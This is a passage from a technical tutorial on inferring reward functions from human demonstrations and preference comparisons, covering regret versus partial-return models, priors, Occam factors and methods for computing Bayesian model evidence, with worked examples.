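An analyst can combine these assumptions, for instance by giving a short-sighted person a fixed error rate and dividing their options by density. But adding parameters doesn't guarantee that the model will cover the person's behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fitted rewards, β, a random-choice rate and a discount factor together to 100 trajectories from a simulated driver with limited attention. Even the best combination failed to capture the behaviour, since none of those parameters can represent a driver who didn't notice a parked car.

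The four models make clearly different predictions in the simple situations in the table below. The table uses β = 1, a fixed error rate ε = 0.2, one step of lookahead with Boltzmann errors, and Boltzmann choice over whole routes. The fixed-error model splits ties evenly between routes, and LESS treats near-copies as one option.

| Situation | Chance of | Boltzmann | ε-optimal | Bounded lookahead | LESS |
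|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dissimilar options, one immediately worse by 5 | the worse option | 0.7% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Six dissimilar options, five of them immediately worse by 1 | the best option | 35% | 83% | 35% | 35% |
| A reward of 1 now, or 5 beyond the horizon | taking the 1 | 1.8% | 10% | 73% | 1.8% |
| One left-hand route and three near-copies on the right, all equally good | the left-hand route | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

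## Choosing candidate models for comparisons between two behaviours

A person who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to say which of two attempts at it was better. Systems that learn from such comparisons usually show people pairs of segments, which are short runs of states and actions from longer trajectories. The main models give each segment a score and apply the Boltzmann formula to find the probability of preferring segment σ₁ to segment σ₂:

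P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [score(σ₁) − score(σ₂)]))

The models differ in how they compute the score, and therefore in what a preference implies about the reward.

### Partial return and regret

The partial-return model scores a segment of behaviour by the total reward collected within it. Nearly all the recent work reviewed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) assumed this model. The paper proposes scoring segments by regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour departs from optimal decisions.

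The formula for regret is simplest when actions have deterministic outcomes. As before, V*(s) is the value of optimal behaviour from state s. If an action in state s_t earns r_t and leads to s_{t+1}, the most the agent can now achieve, counting what it just earned, is r_t + V*(s_{t+1}). The regret of that step is the amount lost:

regret(step t) = V*(s_t) − [r_t + V*(s_{t+1})]

Adding up the steps, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the start value, minus the reward collected, minus the end value:

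regret(σ) = V*(s_start) − Σ r_t − V*(s_end)

Regret is zero if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. The score is regret with its sign reversed.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step it takes until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. V* at the start is −5. In one segment the van drives two steps towards the destination, to a place where V* is −3. In the other it drives two steps the wrong way, to a place where V* is −7. Both segments collect −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets are:

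- towards the destination: −5 − (−2) − (−3) = 0
- away from it: −5 − (−2) − (−7) = 4

With β = 1, the regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

The models can also predict opposite choices. If there is a coin worth 1 where the wrong-way segment ends, and the van can collect it only once, that segment's return becomes −1, and the partial-return model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. Its regret is still 3, so the regret model gives it a 5% chance.

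The two models make the same predictions when transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both end in terminal states. The start values then cancel, and the end values are zero because no reward follows a terminal state, so only the reward collected remains. In a deterministic task, the models also agree whenever the two segments share both a start state and an end state, because the end values then cancel too.

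### Luck and expectations about the future

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above would count bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* averages over the action's possible outcomes. An optimal action has zero regret even if it turns out badly.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the version that includes luck as a separate model. Its score is the change in expected return:

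score(σ) = Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start)

This equals the negated regret when transitions are deterministic, but the two can differ when transitions are random. Suppose an agent can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and win 4 or lose 6 with equal probability. The bet is worth −1 on average. A person compares a segment in which the agent accepts and wins with one in which it declines. The table gives the predictions for this case and the two van examples, with β = 1.

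| Comparison | Chance of preferring | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away | towards | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away to a coin | towards | 27% | 95% | 95% |
| Winning an unfavourable bet, or declining it | the win | 98% | 98% | 27% |

Both regret and change in expected return assume that the person knows V*, which requires correct beliefs about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) drops this assumption. Its bootstrapped-return model scores a segment as Σ r_t + V(s_end), where V is the person's own estimate of future reward and may be wrong. In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer the robot to head for the left edge, expecting it to reappear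 on the right. A learner that assumes correct beliefs would infer that there is something valuable on the left. A learner that uses the bootstrapped model can attribute the preference to V instead of changing its estimate of the reward.

Unlike the regret model, the bootstrapped model doesn't subtract the start value, so the two can disagree when segments start in different places. For example, one van starts three steps from its destination and drives two steps away, while another starts ten steps out and drives two steps closer. If the person's V is correct, the vans' bootstrapped returns are −7 and −10, so the bootstrapped model gives a 95% chance that the person prefers the first van, which ends closer to its destination. Their regrets are 4 and 0, so the regret model gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the second, which drove towards its destination.

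Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation of goals from beliefs can work in principle. They assume that some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person judges a segment by imagining how events will continue from its last state. They also assume that the long-run behaviour of the imagined process does not depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if a pair of r and V reproduces all of the person's preferences between segments, then r ranks complete futures as the person does, even if the person is wrong about how events will continue.

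The method needs a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial people shared a goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

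### What preferences under each model reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by it, over every pair of segments of a given length, are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise, as long as people tend to prefer the segment with lower regret and split evenly when regrets are equal. The proof uses the fact that only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret. These segments rank above all others, so the optimal actions in each state can be identified from the preferences.

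The partial-return model is not identifiable in general, and they give three situations in which it can fail:

- **The person makes no errors.** Suppose a bet either wins w or loses 10, with equal probability, and declining it gives 0. A person who always prefers the higher return will rank winning above declining and declining above losing for any positive w. Their choices can't show whether w is 9, in which case the agent should decline, or 11, in which case it should accept.
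- **Episodes can end at different times.** Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any preference between them. But if the van gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, its best policy is to avoid the destination. Noise in the choices does not help with this problem.
- **Segments are one step long and the discount factor is unknown.** The discount factor doesn't affect the return of a single step, so preferences carry no information about it.

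The second failure directly affects an averaged posterior. When segments are equally long, no number of comparisons reduces the partial-return posterior's uncertainty about the constant, while the regret posterior can narrow. The weight on partial return therefore partly determines how unsure the system remains about whether the person wants an episode to end.

These theorems describe how much people would reveal if they followed a given model exactly, but they are not evidence that people do. Even the regret theorem guarantees only the right optimal policies for the environment where people made the comparisons, which is a weaker result than recovering θ.

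### How well the models fit human preferences

To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues collected preferences for their 2022 study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and cells could also contain coins worth 1 or roadblocks costing 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After filtering out people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

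Because they knew the true reward, they could test the models without inferring it. They fitted only a scale factor for each model and measured the average loss in log probability on held-out preferences. A model that always predicts an even split has a loss of 0.69 nats per preference. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the preference a person actually expressed.

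The small difference between the last two figures has a large effect on Bayesian weights because it accumulates over the whole data set. A difference of 0.05 nats per preference adds up to about 90 nats over 1,812 preferences, or odds of about 10³⁹ to 1. If these losses were used in place of the evidence, an average that started with equal priors would put practically all its weight on the regret model, even though that model leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

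A second test is more informative about why regret does better than partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment whose state improved more from start to end, though partial return predicts no such relationship. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both subsets large enough to test.

Regret also led to better policies. Knox and colleagues divided the human data into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set, and counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced them, although the policies from regret were nearly always slightly better. Regret also did better in simulations on 100 randomly generated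 deterministic tasks, in which each model learned from preferences that followed it exactly.

The comparison of policies, if anything, favoured partial return, because the study gathered a second batch of comparisons solely to improve that model's results. Without them, its policies were worse than random. But the participants had just learned the exact rewards and practised the task, which probably made it easier for them to recognise good decisions. The task was also deterministic, so the results support the change-in-expected-return model as strongly as they support regret. A candidate set for a task that involves chance should contain both models.

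### When a partial-return learner receives regret-based preferences

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems that assume partial return have worked so well if people judge segments by regret. A partial-return learner fits a number to each action in each state so that the sums of these numbers over a segment explain the preferences. If the preferences are based on regret, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which are the negated regrets of single steps.

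In the van example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learner infers a reward of 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away. A van that maximises this mistaken reward still drives to the destination. More generally, if the learner recovers the advantages exactly, the mistaken reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. It can also be easier to learn from, because it penalises a wrong turn immediately. In simulations, agents learned faster from it than from the true reward.

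Equally long segments don't determine where zero is. Adding 1.5 to every number gives +1.5 for a step towards the destination and −0.5 for a step away, without changing any preference. The van now earns 1 each time it drives forward and back, so it will do this for ever instead of finishing. The 2023 study tested this mechanism in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. It compared maximising the mistaken reward over time with choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which did better. Including segments that continue after the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

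For a system meant to learn θ, the mistaken reward is a more serious error than this suggests. If a bridge opens behind the van, the quickest route might now begin with what used to be a wrong turn. The true reward of −1 per step would still lead to the best route, but the learned reward would still give a penalty of 2 for each step in that direction, because it encodes the old map.

This substitution is only possible if the reward model can assign any number to each state and action. If θ contains only a penalty per step and the value of a coin, the partial-return model gives each of two equally long segments without coins a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever θ is. Under that model, a person's consistent preference for the van heading the right way therefore provides no information about θ.

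The opposite mistake can lead to bad policies. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent that receives a slightly negative reward for staying in a good state and zero reward for moving to a bad one, where every action gives a reward of −1. A person who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving. A learner that interprets this preference as evidence that moving is the better decision will leave the good state.

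For language models, people usually compare two single responses, so each segment is one step long. Knox and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning procedures work identically whether the learned scores are rewards or optimal advantages. Such comparisons give no basis for weighting one model over the other in an average. The distinction matters when a system uses the scores to plan a multi-turn conversation, because it can add up rewards over turns but should act on advantages one turn at a time.

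### Influencing people to follow a model

An analyst can also try to influence people to compare behaviours the way a chosen model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three interventions on tasks similar to the delivery task. The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. This is impractical in practice because it requires the true reward, but it shows whether people can be influenced at all. The second trained people to calculate one of the two scores. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

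They measured success by how well the target model predicted each group's preferences compared with those of a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 for partial return, 43 for regret, 42 controls | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same task | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | p < 0.01 | none |
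| Changing the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | small, not significant |

Regret training may have failed to carry over to a new task because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing and following the model than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because in that experiment regret already predicted the choices of the untrained control group better than partial return predicted the choices of people trained to use it.

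A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random location, which separates regret from change in expected return. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to shift preferences towards the change-in-expected-return model, but that shift wasn't significant. It unintentionally shifted preferences towards the regret model, and this shift was significant (p < 0.05).

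Most of the groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual preferences rather than people. Preferences from the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The effect of displaying the scores is the best-supported result. Learning from the influenced preferences with the matching model usually produced near-optimal policies more often than learning from the control group's preferences. The main exception was training people in partial return, which made their preferences fit the model better but led to worse policies. The study attributes this to the model's identifiability problems.

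The main implication for averaging is that the best-fitting model depends partly on the question asked. Weights learned from one interface may not apply to another, and pooling answers to differently worded questions can mix several models in one data set. The study suggests using this dependence to collect separate data sets under different models. In a lottery, for instance, preferences based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

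### Beliefs about the agent

The regret model assumes that people judge an action by what an optimal agent could do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead judge it by what they expect this particular agent to do. Their belief-based model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under π_belief, the policy that people expect the agent to follow after training.

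Suppose a short road along a cliff is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −50 if it falls off, while a long inland road is worth 6. A labeller who trusts the car completely sees the cliff road as better by 4 and has a 98% chance of preferring it. One who expects the car to fall 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and has a 12% chance of preferring it. Both have the same reward function. Someone using the regret model would attribute the second labeller's choice to different wants, such as a dislike of speed.

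To test whether beliefs affect preferences, Dandekar and colleagues showed people videos from a driving simulator. One group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis included 46 people per group, out of 259 who took part. People who saw the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who saw the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the controls.

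It is less clear that beliefs about the car caused the difference, because watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. People who had seen the crashes did write less favourably about the car's abilities, which supports the study's explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could be different.

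To be a candidate, the belief-based model needs a description of π_belief. Dandekar and colleagues used a single number in their simulations, the fraction of the time the labeller expects the agent to act at random. An analyst could infer this number along with θ, and setting it to zero recovers the regret model. It would be better not to assume that labellers view the agent accurately, given how easily one video seems to have influenced them.

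### Limited attention

All the models so far treat a nearly even split as a sign that two options have similar scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that an even split can also mean that people failed to notice an important difference. In his model, the log odds of choosing one option over another in comparison z are

log odds = η_z + β_z Δ_z

Δ_z is the difference in reward the person would see after full consideration, β_z is the attention the person gives the comparison, and η_z is a default tendency, such as favouring the first option or the one with a familiar format. Unlike the rationality coefficient in the Boltzmann model, β_z can change from one comparison to the next. A reward difference of 0.2 with an attention of 1 and a difference of 4 with an attention of 0.05 both lead to a 55% preference. The second case could arise when a well-written answer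 has a serious error that is hard to spot.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Attention is 0.1 when people compare A with B, 0.05 for A with C and 0.5 for B with C, and there are no default tendencies. A then beats both B and C 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62.2% of the time. People choose the better option more often in every pair, but a standard model with one fixed score per option, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks options by total wins. It puts B first because B beats C so often.

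With fixed scores, the log odds must add up to zero around any cycle of comparisons, but here going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of language models, and found more inconsistency around cycles than sampling error would explain. This is good evidence against a single score for each model, but weaker evidence for limited attention, because the votes come from many people and differences in taste could also produce cycles.

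Limited attention is difficult to include in an average because the choices depend only on the product of attention, β_z, and the difference in reward, Δ_z. An analyst who lets attention vary freely can therefore explain any preference with almost any difference in reward. Xing proves that more comparisons of the same kind don't solve this. The model becomes useful if something other than the choices provides information about attention. In a separate data set on visual judgements, he found that response times provided information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not.

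### What each θ costs to evaluate

Partial return takes little computation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the system adds up the features of each segment once, and each new θ then requires only one weighted sum per segment. Regret requires V* and Q*, which depend on the best behaviour under θ, so the system has to solve a new planning problem for each new θ.

Knox and colleagues avoid repeated planning with an approximation. They choose a set of policies in advance and calculate how much of each feature every policy would collect from each state. They then estimate V* for any θ as the highest value that any policy in the set achieves, using a smooth version of this maximum in practice. The maximum is never above V*, but it could be far below if none of the policies suits that θ. In model averaging, such errors would affect the regret model's likelihood but not the partial-return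 model's, so they could distort the weights.

An average over both families has to do the following for each θ:

1. Calculate the partial return of every segment.
2. Find or approximate V* and Q*.
3. Use them to calculate the regret of every segment, and the change in expected return if that model is a candidate.
4. Multiply the probabilities of all the observed preferences together, separately for each model.

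In the van example, suppose the coin is worth either 1 or 6, with equal prior probability, and the person prefers the segment in which the van drives away from the destination to collect it. If the coin is worth 6, the best plan is to fetch it first, so V* at the start rises from −5 to −3 and the system has to recalculate the regrets.

| Value of the coin | Probability of the choice under partial return | Probability of the choice under regret |
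|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Under partial return, this choice is weak evidence of the coin's value, because the person would probably make it either way. It raises the probability that the coin is worth 6 from 50% to 58%. Under regret, the probability rises to 95%, because the detour is only sensible if the coin is valuable. If the two models start with equal weights, the choice changes them to 0.65 for partial return and 0.35 for regret, and the averaged probability is 71%.

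The system must solve one planning problem for each value of θ it considers, regardless of the number of comparisons. If it also learns from demonstrations in the same environment, it can reuse the Q* values from these solutions in the action-level Boltzmann model.

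## Setting the priors and computing the model weights

Averaging the candidate models requires a prior for every unknown and the evidence for each model. The priors need more care than when fitting a single model, because a change of prior that barely affects what a model implies about the reward can change that model's weight tenfold.

### The procedure

1. Define the reward parameter θ so that it means the same thing in every model, for instance by measuring all of a driver's rewards in dollars of toll.
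2. Choose one prior on θ and use it in every model.
3. Choose priors for the parameters that belong to particular models, such as β, the error rate ε, the planning horizon h or the LESS bandwidth σ.
4. Give each model a prior probability p(M).
5. Compute each model's evidence from the same set of choices. If λ stands for the model's own parameters, the evidence is p(D | M) = ∫∫ p(D | θ, λ, M) p(θ) p(λ | M) dθ dλ.
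6. Multiply each model's evidence by its prior probability, then divide by the total to get the model weights.
7. Draw samples of θ from each model's posterior in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a set of 10,000 draws contains 9,000 from the first model and 1,000 from the second.

Step 6 usually requires logarithms. In *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling*, Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2017) found a log evidence of about −3,800 for 3,000 card choices, a probability too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Subtracting the largest log evidence from each model's log evidence before exponentiating avoids the problem and leaves the weights unchanged.

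Equal model priors in step 4 favor an idea if several of the candidate models are versions of it. Suppose the set contains a Boltzmann model and three lookahead models, with horizons of 1, 2 and 3 steps. Equal priors then imply a 75% chance that the person is short-sighted. An analyst who considers short-sightedness as likely as not should give the Boltzmann model a prior of 1/2 and each lookahead model 1/6.

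### The scale of the reward

Choices often fail to determine the scale of the reward. Suppose a driver takes road A, which is worth 1, on 80 of 100 trips, and road B is worth an unknown amount r. The best-fitting Boltzmann model satisfies

β(1 − r) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

This gives r = −1.77 if β is 0.5, r = −0.39 if β is 1, and r = 0.31 if β is 2. The known value of road A fixes the units but doesn't determine β. To estimate β, the analyst needs choices between two options of known value, such as a free road and an otherwise identical road with a toll of 1. If the driver takes the free road 73% of the time, β is 1.

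The same ambiguity appears in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave both the utilities and the noise parameter uniform priors on bounded intervals. The choice of intervals therefore affects whether the posterior attributes consistent behaviour to strong preferences or to low noise.

Under a fixed-error model, the 100 trips show only that r is below 1. If the prior on r is uniform from −10 to 10, the posterior is uniform from −10 to 1, with a mean of −4.5. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, r has a posterior mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

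If the two models had equal weight, the averaged mean would be about −2.5. Doubling the prior's range to between −20 and 20 lowers the fixed-error mean to −9.5 and the averaged mean to −5, while the Boltzmann posterior stays the same. The averaged reward therefore combines a scale set by the data with one set by the prior.

This matters a lot if the system is used to decide whether avoiding road B is worth a toll of 3, but not if it is only used to infer which road the driver prefers, since both models give the same answer to that. For the toll decision, the analyst should either collect choices that involve known amounts or base the prior on outside knowledge, such as the tolls that drivers generally pay.

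### What a wide prior costs

A model loses evidence if its prior covers many parameter values that predict the choices badly, as the Boltzmann model's did in the two-roads example. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, write this as

evidence = (highest likelihood) × W,

where W is the Occam factor, a number between 0 and 1. For one parameter with a uniform prior,

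W = Δ_ℓ / Δ_θ.

Δ_θ is the width of the prior. Δ_ℓ is the area under the likelihood curve divided by its height, which is roughly the width of the range that the data support.

For example, suppose a driver chooses between two roads whose known values differ by 1, and takes the better road on 80 of 100 trips. The best-fitting β is 1.39 and Δ_ℓ is 0.63. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 5, W is 0.126, which lowers the log evidence by 2.1 nats. With a uniform prior from 0 to 50, W is 0.0126, which lowers it by 4.4 nats. Widening the prior tenfold lowers the log evidence by a further ln 10, or 2.3 nats, although it hardly changes the posterior for β.

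A rival model fixes β at 1. Letting β vary improves the best log likelihood by 1.3 nats, which is less than either penalty. If the two models start with equal prior probabilities, the fixed model ends with a weight of 0.69 when the other model uses the narrower prior on β and 0.96 when it uses the wider one.

Widening the prior on a well-determined parameter lowers the model's log marginal likelihood, and these penalties add up across parameters, so widening three such priors tenfold lowers it by 6.9 nats. There is no penalty for a parameter that the data don't constrain, because the likelihood is equally high across the whole prior. A prior on θ that every model shares can therefore still favour some models over others.

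In the earlier example with unknown r, suppose the fixed-error model has ε = 0.4, so that it can predict 80% exactly, as the Boltzmann model can. With a prior on r from −10 to 10, the Boltzmann model's Occam factor is 0.63/20, or 0.03, because only a narrow range of r explains the trips. The fixed-error model's factor is 11/20, or 0.55, because any r below 1 explains them. Equal model priors then give the fixed-error model a weight of 0.95. Widening the prior on r to run from −100 to 100 raises that weight to 0.994. An analyst who widens the prior on θ to appear neutral therefore moves weight towards the model under which the data reveal least about the reward.

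According to *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (Martino and Llorente, 2026), wide priors are a reasonable way to express ignorance when estimating parameters but are highly informative when comparing models. As a prior widens without limit, the evidence falls to zero. A flat prior over an infinite range is improper, meaning that it does not integrate to 1. It leaves the evidence undefined because the analyst could multiply the prior by any constant.

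They identify one exception, which is when all the models belong to the same parametric family and share the same improper prior. The constant then cancels and the weights are well defined. An analyst could therefore compare Boltzmann models with β fixed at 0.5, 1 and 2 under a flat prior on r, but the weights can still be misleading. All three models fit the 80 trips equally well, yet the area under the likelihood is proportional to 1/β, so their weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. The trips contain no separate information about β, and the model with β = 0.5 gets the most weight only because a wider range of r is consistent with the trips. The exception doesn't cover the fixed-error model, because its likelihood stays constant for all r below 1 and the area under it is infinite.

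More data reduces the influence of prior width. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) reports simulations with 100 data sets for each combination of prior width and sample size. A rival model was selected more often when the true model's prior was wider, but the effect was noticeable only in small samples. Reward learning often uses small samples because each demonstration takes a person's time.

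One way to choose a prior's width is to check what the prior predicts before looking at the choices. For example, a uniform prior on β from 0 to 50 makes frequent mistakes very unlikely. It puts 90% of its probability above 5, and even at β = 5, a person picks an option that is worse by 1 only 0.7% of the time. It also helps to recompute the weights with each prior half as wide and twice as wide, which changes the log evidence by about 0.7 nats per well-determined parameter. If this changes which model leads, the data aren't enough to determine which model is best.

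### A Bayes factor from 37 people

The Bayes factor from the LESS user study is simple enough to work out by hand. Of the 37 people who saw three similar routes on the right, 15 went left, against predictions of 47.5% from LESS and 23.2% from the trajectory-level Boltzmann model. The factor in favour of LESS is therefore

(0.475/0.232)¹⁵ × (0.525/0.768)²² ≈ 11,

or 2.4 nats. Each person who went left doubles the odds of LESS, and each person who went right divides them by about 1.5. With equal priors, LESS gets a weight of 0.92.

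This calculation treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, but that group contained only 40 people, 19 of whom went left. We can instead give the underlying share a uniform prior and estimate it from both groups' choices. The Bayes factor then falls to 3.7, and the weight on LESS falls to 0.79. The Boltzmann model does better in this version because it allows for the possibility that the left-hand route was more attractive than the control group's choices suggested.

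Neither figure includes a penalty for prior width, because the calculation assumes LESS treats the three right-hand routes as exact duplicates. A tenfold wider prior on a single well-determined parameter would lower LESS's log evidence by 2.3 nats, nearly as much as the data from the 37 people contributed.

The penalty for an unknown bandwidth σ is smaller, because LESS makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann model when σ is far too small or far too large. Suppose a tenth of the prior on σ falls in the range where the three routes count as one option, and the rest leads to the Boltzmann prediction. The Bayes factor of 11 becomes 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0, and the factor of 3.7 becomes 1.3. The corresponding weights on LESS are 0.67 and 0.56. The study gives some reason to prefer LESS, but an analyst could reasonably report anything from a slight preference to a weight of over 0.9.

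### Ways of computing the evidence

In most models, the integral in step 5 has no exact formula. *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) identifies estimating the evidence as the most computationally demanding part of Bayesian model selection, because it requires running each model many times. In reward learning, each run can require solving a new planning problem. The table lists the main ways to estimate the evidence.

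| Method | How it works | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Adds up prior times likelihood over a grid of parameter values | A handful of unknowns and fast planning |
| Sampling from the prior | Averages the likelihood over random draws from the prior | Few choices, so that the posterior is nearly as wide as the prior |
| Bridge sampling | Compares draws from the posterior with draws from a simpler distribution fitted to it | Dozens of continuous parameters and a posterior with one main peak |
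| Nested sampling | Moves from the whole prior into regions of ever higher likelihood | A moderate number of parameters, including posteriors with several peaks |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Updates a population of hypotheses after each observation | Choices that arrive one at a time, or plans that change along the way |
| Reversible-jump sampling | Lets one random walk move between models and records how long it spends in each | Many simple models |

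Enumeration is the safest choice when there is enough compute for it, since its only error comes from the spacing of the grid. With 20 values for each of five unknowns, the grid has 3.2 million points, but there may be far fewer planning problems to solve. In an action-level Boltzmann model, β affects the choice probabilities but not Q*, so one solution serves every value of β. This shortcut doesn't work for the agents of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, because those agents account for their own future noise when they plan.

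Sampling from the prior is the simplest alternative. Gronau and colleagues illustrate it with a person who answers 2 of 10 true/false questions correctly. With a uniform prior on the person's success rate, the exact evidence is 1/11, or 0.0909, and averaging the likelihood over just 12 draws gave 0.0945. The method becomes unreliable when the data support only a small part of the prior. With the prior on β from 0 to 50, only about 1 draw in 80 would fall in the range that the driver's 100 trips support, and those few draws would determine the estimate.

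Bridge sampling starts with draws from the posterior, which standard software can produce without knowing the evidence. The analyst fits a simple distribution g, usually a normal distribution, to half of the draws and then takes new draws from g. The evidence is

p(D) = E_g[p(D | θ) p(θ) b(θ)] / E_post[g(θ) b(θ)],

where θ here stands for all of the model's parameters. The first average is over draws from g, and the second is over the other half of the posterior draws. The bridge function b(θ) gives little weight to regions where one of the two distributions has almost no probability, so a few extreme draws can't dominate the result. The best choice of b depends on the evidence itself, so the method begins with a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing.

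Gronau and colleagues tested how accurately the evidence can be estimated for a reinforcement-learning model of human choice. Thirty people each drew 100 cards from four decks with different wins and losses. The model has three parameters per person and uses a version of the Boltzmann rule in which choices can become more or less random over time. When they fitted the model to each person separately, the estimated error in the evidence was at most 2%. They also fitted a hierarchical version, which links the 30 people through shared group parameters and has 96 parameters in all. The estimated errors for this full model and three restricted versions were between 10% and 16%.

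Even a 16% error amounts to only 0.15 nats, far less than the effect of some choices of prior. The same study narrowed the range of one parameter from between −5 and 5 to between −2 and 2, partly to prevent numerical overflow. For a person whose data clearly place the parameter within the narrower range, this raises the log evidence by ln 2.5, or 0.9 nats, and the total gain would be 27 nats if this were true of all 30 people. An analyst comparing this model with another would need to justify that range far more carefully than the choice of sampling method.

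When one model is a special case of another, the Savage–Dickey ratio avoids most of the computation. It gives the Bayes factor for the larger model as the prior density at the special value divided by the posterior density there. For the driver with the known road values, the prior density at β = 1 is 0.2 and the posterior density is 0.44. The ratio is 0.46, which favours the model that fixes β at 1 by a factor of 2.2. This agrees with that model's weight of 0.69 in the earlier comparison.

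The other shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model by ½ ln n nats per parameter, where n is the number of observations. For 100 choices, the penalty is 2.3 nats per parameter, regardless of the analyst's prior. Gronau and colleagues consider the criterion suitable for rough comparisons but warn that it assumes a particular prior structure, which may conflict with what the analyst knows.

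Nested sampling suits posteriors with several separate peaks, which can arise when different rewards explain the same behaviour. It might start with 500 points drawn from the prior. At each step, it discards the point with the lowest likelihood and draws a new one with a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 1/500. To compute the evidence, the method multiplies each discarded likelihood by the share of the prior removed with it and adds up the results. Reaching a region that covers 1.26% of the prior takes about 2,200 replacements, each of which may require solving several planning problems.

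Reversible-jump sampling estimates the weights directly, but Llorente and colleagues warn that it is generally hard to tune and can move poorly between models. Reichelt and colleagues found an example in an analysis of household radon levels that had 12 candidate models. Reversible-jump sampling and a method that estimated each model's evidence separately put most of the weight on different models, although both were estimating the same posterior. Reichelt and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reversible-jump sampling's difficulty with models that have many unknowns. An analyst should therefore compute the weights in two ways before interpreting them.

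### Sequential inverse plan search

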